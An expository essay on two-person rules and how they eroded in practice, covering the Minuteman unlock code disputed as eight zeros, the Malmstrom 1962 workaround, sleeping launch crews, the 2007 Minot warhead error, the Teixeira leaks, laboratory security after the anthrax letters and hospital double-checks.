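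Another defense is to choose the two people from separate units. They are less likely to be friends, and a recruiter knows less about a stranger's debts or drug use. But people in separate units can share habits. The cheating at Malmstrom involved all three missile squadrons, and the surveys found similar attitudes to testing at the other bases. Instructors at the school where all launch officers trained had led some students to expect help on tests. A partner from another unit may also know too little about the work to notice when the other person does something wrong.

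Encouraging people to report also helps, but only up to a point. If everyone who refused the traitor also reported him, his chance of success would fall from 25% to 10%, the chance that the first person he asks says yes. The risk would then be one in 10,000, still 100 times the risk for two people whose loyalties are independent.

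## The Minuteman unlock code reported as eight zeros

The two officers of a Minuteman crew could collude, so a launch also required people outside the room. A second crew in another launch control center normally had to join in, and higher command was meant to provide an unlock code. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the code had provided no protection until 1977 because it was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force denies this, but the documents Blair later produced mostly support him.

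### Why two people were too few

In July 1961, a year before the first missile was due, the Secretary of the Air Force asked a committee chaired by James Fletcher to review Minuteman's safety. Each squadron would have 50 missiles in unmanned silos and five launch control centers. Buried cables would link the silos and centers, so a valid launch command from any center would reach every silo.

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, required two people for almost any operation. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Study Group* (1961) called this a "rule of thumb" and said it was too weak for a system that could fire 50 missiles at once. The committee wanted more than two people involved, and it doubted that people in similar surroundings act independently, noting that hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts.

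The committee first considered stationing at least one more person in a hardened room beside each silo. Nobody would be able to launch the missile until that person threw a switch to restore power to the igniter and the silo door. The Air Force's missile developers objected that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. The committee settled for enable switches inside the launch control centers, but acknowledged that having them in the same room as the launch officers remained a problem.

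Under the compromise, the extra step no longer required an extra person. A code known only to higher command could make up for this, because the crew's switch would not work without it.

The committee also wanted a simple wall between the two officers, so that neither could coerce the other during a launch. The Air Force apparently did not build it. In the University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016), Mitch Cannon, a retired chief master sergeant, describes a launch control center from about 1968 that had no partitions.

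### From the order to the launch

A launch would have begun with a coded voice message over a loudspeaker. The crew checked the message against sealed authenticators, which they kept with the two launch keys in a small red safe. The safe had two locks, and each officer could open one of them.

The crew also had to enable the missiles before they would accept a launch command. In Wiese's article *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force code specialist compares this step to cocking a pistol. The officers then turned their keys together, at switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says the two key turns counted as one launch "vote", and the missiles needed a second vote from another launch control center or an airborne command post.

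The table shows whom each step brought in, and what remained of it if the crews already knew the unlock code.

| Step | Whom it brought in | If every crew knew the code |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating the order | Higher command, if the crew followed procedure | Unchanged |
| Enabling the missiles | Higher command, whatever the crew wanted | Nobody outside the crew |
| Turning the keys | Both officers | Unchanged |
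| Second launch vote | Another crew | Unchanged |

Authentication could not stop a disloyal crew, because the two officers could open the safe and take out the keys without any order. A code they did not know could have stopped them. If each of the eight wheels on the panel had ten digits, there were 100 million possible settings, and a crew trying one every ten seconds would have needed about 32 years to try them all. If the crews knew the code, four officers in two centers could have launched missiles without an order. In the 1961 design, the second center's launch vote started the countdown even if another crew had sent a command to inhibit the launch.

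One retelling, We Are The Mighty's *The US nuclear launch code during the Cold War*, gives the code as twelve zeros and claims that a single deranged launch officer could have started a nuclear war. Even if he knew the code, that officer would have needed his partner's key and normally a second crew.

The second crew was not always needed, though. In the 1961 design, one center's vote could launch the squadron after a six-hour delay, so the last center to survive an attack could still fire. In peacetime, the delay gave other crews time to inhibit the launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set the minimum delay at 30 minutes or six hours, depending on the system version. The code specialist in Wiese's article says, "One crew can't launch by themselves," which is true only if another crew is able and willing to stop them.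 In a 2008 letter, *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer*, Blair wrote that confusion, negligence or sabotage could keep the other crews from acting, and that one crew's vote could then launch as many as 50 missiles.

### Blair's claim and the Air Force's denial

Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and left the Air Force in 1974. In his column *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), he described a recent conversation with Robert McNamara, who had been Secretary of Defense when the Air Force deployed the missiles. McNamara said he had personally made sure the missiles had special locks. Blair told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

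According to the column, SAC had quietly set the locks to zeros to get around the safeguard. Blair recalled that, as part of the launch checklist, crews had to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed a digit other than zero.

Blair caused some confusion by calling the locks permissive action links. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) that a permissive action link is part of the weapon itself, while Blair was describing a control on the missile's launch. A thief who removed the warhead would not have needed Minuteman's unlock code. President Kennedy's 1962 order on weapon locks covered weapons in Europe, not Minuteman missiles in the United States, although retellings such as Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) say that SAC used the zeros to evade it.

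The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* reported the answer in January 2014: "A code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair later quoted the wording as "to enable or launch." The Air Force also told Congress that a missile must be enabled and launched through separate processes, and that the launch control centers do not store the codes.

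### What the documents prove

Blair (2015) replied with quotations from two technical manuals, a launch checklist and SAC's official history for 1977.

The June 1973 version of the first manual shows the launch enable panel with all eight thumbwheels at zero and gives 00000000 as their setting "under normal conditions." This does not prove that the unlock code was eight zeros, because a lock can be left at zeros and open only with another number. The 1978 manual also gave a normal setting, P7 repeated six times, which was not the unlock code.

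The checklist is stronger evidence. At step 5 a crew member moved the enable switch to ENABLE, and no earlier step had anyone dial in a code. If the checklist was complete, the wheels stayed at zeros while the crew enabled the missiles. Blair writes that he and thousands of other former crew members can confirm this. SAC could have used a separate war-order document to tell crews to dial a code, but this is unlikely, because when crews did have to enter an unlock code, in the March 1978 revision, the checklist included a step for it.

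The comparison between 1973 and 1978 uses a Minuteman II manual for the earlier year and a Minuteman III manual for the later one. Some of the differences could therefore be due to the change of missile, a possibility Blair does not discuss.

The SAC history removes most of that doubt. SAC's own historians completed it in August 1978, decades before the dispute over the zeros, and it records that SAC needed to end each launch control center's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code from the LCC." It does not mention zeros either, but it establishes the more important point that crews already had what they needed to enable the missiles before the change.

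Blair and the Air Force may have meant different things by "code." In the 1973 manual, turning the enable switch released a "secure code" to the panel that sent the enable command. The equipment therefore held a stored code, which probably wasn't eight zeros. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, later panels likewise combined a stored secure code with an unlock code from the launch order. If Air Force officials meant the code that reached the missile, their denial may be literally true. Blair meant the number on the wheels, where eight zeros may have been equivalent to entering no code.

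Even on that reading, the answer to Congress was misleading. Blair reports that it showed the newer panel and stated that crews had needed to receive a code in the 1970s, without mentioning that this became true only in 1977. Blair is almost certainly right that crews before then needed nothing from higher command to enable their missiles, which is the question that matters for the two-person rule.

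His account of how the zeros came about is less well supported. None of the documents he quotes shows who chose them or why. Crews also could not have dialed zeros for the whole period from 1962 to 1977 that news reports usually give. Cannon describes the original Minuteman I panel as having ten toggle switches, one for each missile. Flipping a switch removed the continuous tone that kept its missile safe, so there was no code to set. The modified centers arrived in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so the zeros lasted about a decade at most at those sites, though crews had been able to enable missiles by themselves from the start.

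### The case for speed

SAC had a serious reason to resist anything that might prevent a launch. The 1961 specifications required the missiles to launch within two minutes of the alert signal. The Fletcher committee did not at first understand the rush, since it made a mistaken launch more likely, but accepted that a quick launch could save missiles from being destroyed in their silos.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how little time there was to decide on a launch. Early-warning radars, deployed in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. In a 1975 study, the RAND Corporation estimated that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. With only the radars' warning, that left about eight minutes to assess the attack and decide. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning, which meant launching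 before the enemy's warheads arrived, about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974.

The delay was a weak objection, though, because dialing eight digits takes only seconds. SAC's better argument was that an attack on the command centers could kill the people who held the code and leave crews with working missiles they could not fire. In his 2008 letter, Blair gave this fear of "decapitation" as the reason for circumventing the codes.

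But the crews already needed a valid order to launch. A real code would have blocked a legitimate launch only if a surviving commander could send an order but did not have the code, or if the code got garbled on the way. The military later dealt with this danger by giving the codes to many commanders, though not to the launch crews. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who reviewed Blair's information, agreed that SAC had generally resisted technical safeguards for fear that they would make the weapons harder to use in a war. With hindsight, he called its preference for readiness over safety "unwise in the extreme," Commonplace Facts reports.

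In the same letter, Blair corrected another common error, the claim in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* that only the president or his successors had the numbers that enabled the missiles. He wrote that the military held all the codes for authenticating launch orders and unlocking missiles, and that the president's own codes were neither necessary nor sufficient to enable them. A real unlock code would therefore have involved higher military command, but it would not have guaranteed that the president had given the order.

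### Rivet Save

SAC removed the code from the launch control centers in 1977 as part of Rivet Save, a program to reduce staffing. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, crews had worked tours of 36 to 40 hours, alternating shifts of eight to twelve hours underground with rest periods above ground. In July 1977 SAC switched to a single 24-hour shift, which eliminated the need for a relief crew on site and cut the number of crew members by a third. In return, SAC let one officer sleep in the center while the other kept watch, which Blair says crews had already been doing against the rules.

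The two-person rule did not work for part of every shift because one officer was asleep. According to its history, SAC guarded against an unauthorized launch during those hours by removing the enabling code from the centers and installing a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew entered an unlock code from the launch order. The history, as Blair quotes it, does not explain how one officer who was awake could have turned both keys. He might have forced his partner to help, which was the danger the Fletcher committee's wall was meant to address.

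A National Park Service account, which the blog Atomic Annhilation reposted in *how to launch a Nuclear Missile!* (2014), describes the new sequence. The launch message contained a six-character code, which the deputy commander dialed into the thumbwheels before throwing the enable switch. It also contained a two-digit number that selected the missiles to launch, values to compare with the sealed authenticators, and a reference time for the key turn. A crew could finish all these steps in less than five minutes, so SAC could evidently use a real code and still launch quickly.

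Blair's 2004 column implies that his warnings helped cause the change. He had warned the Air Force that terrorists could seize a launch control center, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article urging it to activate the locks. Bellovin also credited the article with a swift official response. The passage Blair later quoted from SAC's history gives only the sleeping crews as the reason for the change. His warnings may have helped, but the savings on staff are the better-documented reason.

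Rivet Save weakened the two-person rule inside each launch center, because an officer whose partner was asleep had more opportunity to tamper with equipment unseen. It also strengthened outside control, because two crews who conspired to launch now needed an unlock code that launch officers did not have.

### How the Air Force handles the codes now

The National Security Agency supplies the launch, enable and encryption codes for today's Minuteman III missiles, and the Air Force changes them every year. Until recently, maintenance teams had to open every silo to do this, which could take up to 20 hours at each site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (Noffsinger, 2024) reports that in 2024 crews sent the new codes from the launch control centers to all nine missile squadrons for the first time. With the new method, silos are open about 1,800 fewer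 hours a year. This also reduces a danger the Fletcher committee had found in the original design, in which a person maintaining one silo could have learned enough from its equipment to fire the whole squadron.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid any individual or courier team from having a combination of codes and devices that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon. Two people must control any device that holds readable codes until someone overwrites, replaces or destroys the codes. At least two launch control centers must normally be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in a squadron. A launch vote from a single center still takes effect after a delay of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other crews time to notice it and stop the launch.

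One officer may still sleep on duty unless the authenticators are out of their locked container, someone may have compromised a code, or only one center is in control. Both officers must also stay awake when there is a visitor, but certain senior commanders may come in while one officer sleeps if they do not know the current unlock values.

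## Rules relaxed by crews and commanders

SAC took the enabling code out of launch officers' reach before it officially let them sleep on duty. Crews and commanders have also relaxed two-person rules without adding a comparable safeguard, usually because they were in a hurry or tired. When a rule would have been expensive, the people it would have applied to have sometimes persuaded officials not to impose it.

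### Malmstrom in October 1962

On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. At Malmstrom, builders had just finished Alpha flight, a group of ten Minuteman silos with one launch control center, but the contractors had not completed their tests. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, told the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to see whether he could put all ten missiles on alert and to find a way to launch them.

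The missiles needed launch commands from two different centers, and the wing had only one. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*, by the wing's historian (Hallsell, 2021), describes how Andrus's airmen got around this by wiring the essential part of a second launch control unit into the circuits of Alpha's center, so that two crews could sit there together and turn four keys at once.

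They therefore bypassed the safeguard of a second center. Four people still had to act, but they were now in the same room, where one could persuade or threaten the others. There was also no crew elsewhere to notice an improper launch command and inhibit it.

SAC did add another safeguard. It asked the Air Force's missile developers to check whether the flight could launch by accident, and the system passed. SAC still had the steel silo lids closed, disconnected and locked by hand, so that a missile launched by mistake would explode in its silo. If a real order came, maintenance crews would have to reconnect the explosive charges that opened the lids and then drive away as fast as they could. Hallsell presents the locked lids as a guard against accidents, but they would also have stopped four disloyal officers in the control center from launching the missiles by themselves. For a few weeks,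 a launch required people at the silo, much as the Fletcher committee had first proposed.

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan gives a darker account of Malmstrom in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of accidents and near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and repeats its conclusion in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, written with Kenneth Waltz. He writes that officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them independently, a serious violation of the safety rules. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out.

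When Sagan presented this at a conference, Connor's press report, *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, emphasized that the officers could have launched without authorization from Washington. Before 1977, however, two centers acting together could have done so at any base, and the change at Malmstrom was that one center was enough.

A third, more alarming version comes from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of nuclear mishaps relies heavily on Sagan's book. The foundation says that no armed guards were available to move the launch-enabling equipment and codes from their usual separate storage, so the wing kept everything in the silo, and a single operator could physically have launched a missile.

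This is hard to reconcile with the four-key account, which has the better source. It comes from the wing's own history and describes the actual wiring, although the wing had a reason to make the arrangement sound careful. Both accounts could be true if four keys were the approved way to launch and storing all the equipment together gave one knowledgeable technician another way. Someone working at the silo might also have been able to reconnect the lid, which would have made SAC's precaution less effective against him.

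It is also unclear who was deceived. Power had asked for the missiles, and Andrus reported to SAC that they had entered the war plan, so SAC headquarters could hardly have believed that a second center was ready. If Sagan is right about the altered evidence, the officers were probably hiding the details of the method, or hiding the method from someone above SAC. The Air Force now tells the story with some pride. *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022) quotes Andrus's conviction that nobody had yet invented a weapon system "that professional Airmen could not outsmart."

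The date when the first missile, Alpha 6, went on alert is also uncertain. Hallsell puts it on the afternoon of October 27. An earlier Air Force account, *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis* (Wright, 2003), says the missile was on alert with an "emergency launch capability" from the single center at 6:16 p.m., apparently on October 24.

The ten missiles added little, though the urgency was real. Alpha flight made up about 5% of the 186 missiles SAC had on alert by November 3, and SAC had its bombers as well. To add those ten, the wing was operating a system whose faults nobody fully understood. Blair quotes a warning from a 1962 crew checklist that, after one type of alarm, about half the conditions for a launch had been met and a single further error could start a countdown. Andrus admitted he had been nervous, and thought that 99% certainty was not enough when a mistake could start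 a world war.

### Crews who slept

Fatigue weakened the rule more gradually. Blair writes that Minuteman crews had been sleeping on alert "all along," in blatant violation of the two-man rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this and many other unofficial "field procedures."

According to *The Minuteman Missile Combat Crew Member*, a history the Association of Air Force Missileers produced for former launch officers, the first crews worked 24-hour alerts six to eight times a month. The Air Force allowed one officer to lie down on a bunk in the control center, though people called this "rest" rather than "sleep." In the summer of 1965, it banned the practice for certain versions of the equipment because of concerns about nuclear safety.

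At first the Air Force made up for the missing rest by adding a third officer to each crew. At Grand Forks in North Dakota, the three usually divided the 24 hours into three two-hour shifts followed by three six-hour shifts, and one officer slept above ground during each shift. Everyone got eight hours to sleep, and two officers were always at the consoles. This required 50% more officers on each alert. After a couple of years SAC went back to crews of two, working the long shared tours that remained in use until Rivet Save. On a typical 40-hour tour, each crew spent 24 hours underground and 16 resting above ground.

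Blair served in the early 1970s, under this last arrangement. His memory of crews breaking the rule fits those years, but not the early 1960s, when resting was permitted. It also suggests that the longer breaks did not stop officers from sleeping below ground, even with 16 hours of rest in their schedule, perhaps because it is hard to stay awake through a quiet night at a console on any schedule.

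The unofficial naps were probably more dangerous than the official ones. To allow official naps, SAC provided first a third officer, then a relief crew, and finally, with Rivet Save, a new code panel. When a crew agreed on its own that one officer would sleep, nothing replaced that officer. The duty roster still listed two officers, so a commander could not tell from it how many hours one of them had been effectively alone with the equipment.

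In 1978 the journalist Ron Rosenbaum published launch officers' claim that one of them could turn both keys with a spoon and a length of string. The claim is untested and hard to reconcile with the distance between the switches, which was 12 feet according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*.

### Minot in 2008 and the open blast doors

On July 12, 2008, three officers of a Minuteman crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a crew rest area while in possession of classified launch code devices. The base was already under scrutiny because a bomber crew had unknowingly flown six nuclear warheads from it less than a year earlier.

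Nobody had authorized the three to sleep while they were responsible for the devices. The Air Force disclosed the incident twelve days later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it removed the captain and two first lieutenants from missile duty, reprimanded them in writing and docked part of their pay for two months. It also put disciplinary letters in the files of six other officers, including two squadron commanders, so it evidently did not think only the crew was at fault.

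The Air Force said there had been no risk to national security. The codes were in locked containers whose combinations only the crew knew, and newer codes had already replaced them. This defense is reasonable because, unlike Walker's used key cards, an expired launch code is useless once all the missiles have the new one.

It is a less convincing defense of the crew. They were lucky that the codes were old. Several officers were supposed to stay awake around the devices to protect them from one another, and the locked box gave less protection against the three people who knew the combination than against a passer-by.

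A related investigation at Minot concerned two officers who allegedly took home classified components from launch control centers in 2005 after saying they had destroyed them. If the allegation was true, the destruction record was false. The components, obsolete by then, had been used to detect tampering.

By 2013 the Air Force allowed one officer in each control center to nap, but only if the blast door was shut. Crews deliberately broke this condition twice that year, at Minot in April and at Malmstrom in May. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* summarizes an Associated Press report that, in each case, one officer slept while the door was open, and that the Air Force punished both the commander and the deputy administratively.

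The door matters because one crew member may be napping, which leaves only one person able to respond to an intruder. The intruder still could not launch anything without the unlock code, but he could damage equipment or try to reach the authenticators. The Air Force had relaxed the two-person rule and relied on the door to make that safe. Crews then relaxed the rule about the door for convenience, without telling anyone or adding another safeguard.

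### The laboratory debate after Ivins

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the person who had mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. The letters killed five people. Ivins had died by suicide a few days before the announcement, so no court tested the case, and some scientists doubt it. The FBI's evidence included the unusually long evenings he had spent alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings.

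*Competing Responsibilities*, a report by the US science and university associations AAAS, AAU and APLU, notes that the accusation led the government to review laboratory security again. One proposal was a two-person rule for anyone working with dangerous pathogens.

The proposal made sense because a thief needs only a few cells and can grow the rest elsewhere, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, just as it did not reveal Walker's. But growing anthrax spores was part of Ivins's job. If he was guilty, a partner could have watched him do much of the work without noticing anything odd, though drying the spores into a powder would have been harder to explain.

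Captain Kenneth Cole, a Defense Department official, told the government's biosecurity advisers that federal regulations already required every laboratory that held the listed pathogens to have a security plan (Cole 2008, *Overview of DoD Biological Select Agent and Toxin (BSAT) Policies*). The regulations did not require a two-person rule, but the Army applied one in its own laboratories as an addition to "biosurety," its program for keeping pathogens safe and making sure that the people who handle them are reliable.

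In its 2009 report *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program*, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, cited cost, safety and morale as arguments against the two-person rule.

Made-up but plausible numbers give a rough estimate of the extra staff time the rule requires. Suppose ten scientists each spend 20 hours a week in containment, and half of those 200 hours already overlap with a colleague's. The laboratory then needs another 100 hours a week from people who are vaccinated, cleared and trained well enough to recognize a wrong act. Under a strict version of the rule, in which the second person only watches, it needs 200 extra hours.

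The effect on safety is less clear. In laboratories at the highest containment level, people work in sealed suits with air hoses. A partner can help a colleague who faints or tears a suit, but someone who is there only to watch is one more person near the needles and infected animals. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) examines the effect on workers in these laboratories, which a rule borrowed from missile bases could easily overlook. Whether to require a second person probably depends on the task. A second person is worth having during work with infected monkeys but is mostly in the way while someone reads culture plates.

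The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the federal government, had to find ways to make laboratory staff more reliable while allowing research to progress, according to the minutes of its April meeting (NSABB, 2009). There was little support for a two-person rule in its discussions. People objected that the rule used too many resources and would be hard to apply in laboratories with few staff. In its final report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board declined to recommend making the rule mandatory. That month, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) similarly warned Congress that strict oversight could improve security but slow research on treatments and vaccines against the same pathogens.

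Cameras were the main alternative. They cost far less than a second scientist and expose nobody to infection, and investigators can return to the recordings years later. But somebody has to watch them. If a reviewer checks a random 5% of sessions, a thief who needs one session has a 95% chance of avoiding review. A thief who needs ten has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰), and less if the reviewer concentrates on late evenings. Cameras are therefore better at detecting the long series of solitary nights that the FBI described than a single theft. Even a reviewer who sees the right session may be unable to tell one clear liquid from another, and will usually be watching after the thief has left.

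In a later report (NIH, 2013), the advisers listed video monitoring and the two-person rule as "potentially useful practices," which left each laboratory free to adopt either or neither. Unlike the missile crews who napped, though, the advisers made their decision openly, gave reasons and named an alternative.

### Why some waivers were right

A strict rule that people cannot keep is worse than a weaker one they can, because their superiors go on relying on the strict one. If Blair is right, SAC was relying in the early 1970s on a second alert officer who was often asleep. With Rivet Save, SAC accepted that officers sleep and added a code to compensate. For the same reason, a laboratory with three staff may be better off with a camera that somebody checks than with a partner who signs the log and leaves.

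Emergencies are another reason to relax a two-person rule. If a researcher collapses in containment, a colleague should go in without waiting for a partner. The rule's protection is lost for only minutes, everyone knows about it, and someone can check the freezers afterwards.

The argument is weaker when the person who grants the waiver also benefits from it. Power wanted more missiles on alert and SAC wanted fewer crew members, and neither was well placed to judge how much the change would reduce safety. Power's waiver is more defensible in one respect, because it had a natural end. On December 11, 1962, the wing put a second flight on alert with its own control center, and no longer needed four keys in one room. The permission to sleep had no such end, and 35 years later crews treated it as so routine that they left the door open.

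A safeguard that replaces a two-person rule also has to work against the same people as the rule did. Locked silo lids would have stopped the officers in Alpha's control center, but perhaps not a technician at the silo. A camera in a laboratory can identify someone who steals a sample, but it can't help prevent the theft unless someone is watching live.

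## Second persons who did not check or did not report

A second person can be present, awake and loyal and still fail to stop a wrong act. At Minot Air Force Base in August 2007, one crew after another handled six nuclear warheads without noticing them. In the intelligence unit where Jack Teixeira worked, colleagues saw that something was wrong but did not tell security officials all they knew. Armed forces don't publish how often a second person catches a wrong act, so the best measurements come from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before one of them gives it.

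### Six warheads leave Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot, in North Dakota, to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, after taking out their nuclear warheads. Each B-52 bomber carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistaken shipment of warheads to a change of schedule. Munitions staff at Minot replaced one of the two pylons due to fly on August 30 with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day, which still listed the original two pylons. The missiles on one of those pylons still had their warheads.

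A cruise missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead, so the procedure required several groups to check for one. The table combines the board's account with a list of failures that Senator Carl Levin read out at a February 2008 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, answering for the Air Force, called the list "pretty accurate."

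| Who | Duty | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Check the status of every weapon inside before any other work starts | Did not check properly |
| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles | Verify the payload before attaching the trailer | Did not verify it |
| Munitions scheduling office | Confirm the pylon's status before allowing the move | Did not confirm it |
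| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting the missiles | Did not verify it |
| Aircrew | Check the payload and safety status of every missile on both pylons | Did not do so, and the commander made no entry in the preflight log |
| Convoy crew at Barksdale | Verify the payload after unloading | Followed the procedure and found the warheads |

A deputy maintenance chief at Minot noticed that the pylon's number did not match the one on the schedule, but he did not tell his supervisor or ask anyone to verify the payload. The public part of the hearing did not establish why.

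It took more than 36 hours for anyone to notice that the warheads were missing. Darnell told the senators that the weapons had always been "in the hands of America's airmen." But under questioning he admitted that the pilots had not known what they were carrying, and that the aircraft had stood at Minot without the extra guards nuclear weapons require. Any two-person rule for nuclear weapons had the same weakness that night, because people apply it only to things they know are nuclear.

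Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the first investigation, said about 25 people had failed in some duty. Around 10 had broken the handling procedures, and another 10 to 15 had been involved in the scheduling errors.

### How the checks wore away

The Defense Science Board found that crews at the B-52 bases had been simplifying these procedures for years and that no one above wing level had reviewed the changes. The check inside the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, and all other work should have waited until it was finished. To save time, convoy crews had started hooking up the trailer while the breakout crew was still checking, in effect assuming the result, and they did so on this occasion too.

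The signs marking pylons of missiles without warheads had also shrunk. Crews used to put placards on several sides of the pylon and ring it with orange cones. By 2007, crews at Minot were using a single sheet of paper, roughly letter-size, placed somewhere on the pylon. The board found no written directive for what the marking should look like.

The Air Force had also dropped a signed handover for bomber weapons because they normally moved only within the base. Each crew had once checked the serial numbers against a form and signed for the weapons before taking them from the previous crew. The Air Force kept this practice for the warheads of land-based missiles, which travel on public roads to their silos.

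The board also talked to other crews, whose checklists told them to "verify which payload is installed." Some crews did not think this meant going to look, so they could honestly tick every box without seeing a warhead.

The Air Force's investigation blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. Senator John Warner pointed out that the same investigation described a long decline in discipline, which is hard to reconcile with an isolated incident. The board's explanation is more convincing, because a few careless airmen would explain one or two missed checks, but not why crews who had nothing to do with the flight were also confused about the procedure. Inspectors also missed the decline, partly because an inspection could require a wing to prepare only one aircraft.

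The crews at Minot also shared a false belief, which can make a series of checks much weaker than it looks. Suppose that each of four crews would miss a warhead 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. All four would then miss it only once in 10,000 moves. But if on one move in 100 all four conclude from the paperwork that there is nothing to find, and so nobody looks, the failure rate is at least one in 100. Adding a fifth crew that reads the same paperwork would not bring it below that.

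The crew at Barksdale had no more reason than the others to expect warheads, but it found them by following the ordinary checklist, so the procedure was good enough when somebody carried it out. The board recommended bringing back the signed handover with serial numbers and storing nuclear weapons apart from everything else. Separate storage is probably the stronger fix, since a hurried crew can copy a serial number from the previous crew's form. More inspections were not an obvious answer, because three and a half years after the flight the board advised the Air Force to inspect its nuclear units less often, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board: Air Force Nuclear Management Needs Improvements*.

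### What Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw

Airman First Class Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. His job gave him access to a Top Secret network, and he shared what he found there with friends on Discord, a chat platform, until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

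His superiors had caught at least the part of this that he did at work. Memos that prosecutors filed in court describe three occasions. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence and putting a note in his pocket. The next month his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence after he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. In January 2023 a sergeant saw him reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his work.

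The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* (December 2023) gives the findings of an investigation that the Secretary of the Air Force ordered separately from the criminal case. The inspector general found that several people in Teixeira's chain of command knew of as many as four questionable incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld some of it from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that the leaks would probably have ended months earlier if any one of them had reported everything. There was no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking information.

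He had plenty of time unobserved on the night shift. Members of the shift could be alone for hours in another part of the building while doing maintenance rounds and other tasks, and there were no controls on what people printed. The inspector general did not give a figure for how much of the shift people spent alone.

In this case, colleagues failed to watch and report each other, but they did not breach a formal two-person rule. The findings do not describe such a rule for computer access or printing, and the night shift's ordinary work would have broken one constantly. A strict rule might have stopped him from printing documents alone. It would have done less to stop him from memorizing material, or from reading documents when this looked like part of his job to the person at the next desk.

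Colleagues noticed him repeatedly over about five months, so the watching worked fairly well, but they failed to report him. People have a strong reason to settle for a warning if they think a report will end the career of a young man who may only be too curious. The unit would probably have learned more from a reporting channel with a mild first response, such as a temporary limit on what he could open, than from another reminder of the duty to report.

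The punishments went well beyond the people who had seen him. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 members, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units.

### What happens when two nurses check a dose

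Nurses make some kind of error in about 20% to 25% of the doses they give, which is often enough for researchers to count how many errors a second nurse prevents. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second nurse the answer beforehand, for example by holding up a syringe and saying, "Five milligrams, yes?"

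For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses made a complete check on 93.5% of them. But 3,296 of the checks were primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 checks, covering 1% of the doses, were independent. The odds of an error after a required double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Each check took an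 average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

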